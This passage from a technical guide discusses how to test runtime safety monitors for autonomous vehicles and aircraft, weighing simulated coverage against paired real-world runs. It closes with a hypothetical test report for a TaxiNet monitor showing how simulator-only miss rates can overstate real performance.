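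The argument for putting coverage before realism is that engineers can try thousands of dangerous situations only in simulation. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark in CARLA, doesn't assume that its results carry over directly to real roads, but it treats systematic stress tests in simulation as a necessary step. It pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one in the same place with the same traffic. If the simulator's flaws affect both routes equally, they largely cancel out in the comparison. Engineers can compare an old and a new monitor in the same way, unless the rendering affects one more than the other, as it might if only one uses images.

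In the track study, cases that were unsafe in simulation were about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as cases that were safe in simulation. The simulator was therefore a good guide to what to test, even though it got some individual runs wrong. But Fremont and colleagues concluded that it wasn't accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

If the goal is to find misses, coverage probably deserves most of the budget, because a false find takes some time to check and a true one can lead to a repair. Adding simulated runs soon stops helping to estimate how often the monitor misses hazards, and for that purpose the money is better spent on paired real runs or on whatever causes the hidden misses.

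### What a test report should state

A reader of a test report needs to know which claim the tests support. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish finding failures, comparing versions, passing or failing a system, and estimating risk in operation, and each needs different evidence. They also recommend publishing the full table of paired results, with failures that occurred only in reality separate from those only in simulation. The entries below are for a hypothetical report on a TaxiNet monitor.

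| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 0.1% of runs contain a miss, in X-Plane, under the attached scenario program |
| Versions | Network, monitor, alarm threshold, fallback and simulator |
| Definition of a miss | More than 2.5 m off the centreline, estimate wrong by more than 1 m, no alarm at least 3 s before |
| Conditions | Nine features, with the range, probability and source for each |
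| Not tested | Wind, night, drizzle, other aircraft |
| Random runs | 3,000 runs, 150 hazards, no miss; at 95% confidence, below 0.1% of runs and 2% of hazards |
| Adaptive search | 200 runs, no miss; planted miss found in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Coverage | Every pair of feature values, 0.15% of all combinations |
| Paired real runs | 60 random cases: 58 clean in both, 2 misses only in reality, none only in simulation |
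| Real miss rate | 3.3%, with a 95% upper limit of about 10% |

Without the last two rows, this monitor would look at least 30 times better than the real runs suggest. The 0.1% limit is correct for the simulator, but a reader who sees only that line could easily mistake it for a limit on real misses.

The report should also list the changes that would make its results out of date. Retraining the network, replacing a camera or updating the simulator can change which simulated results carry over. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest recording which comparison supports which claim, so that engineers can repeat only the tests affected by a change. For example, a new camera would require new paired runs, but the proof that the median of three readings is accurate when at least two of them are accurate would still hold.
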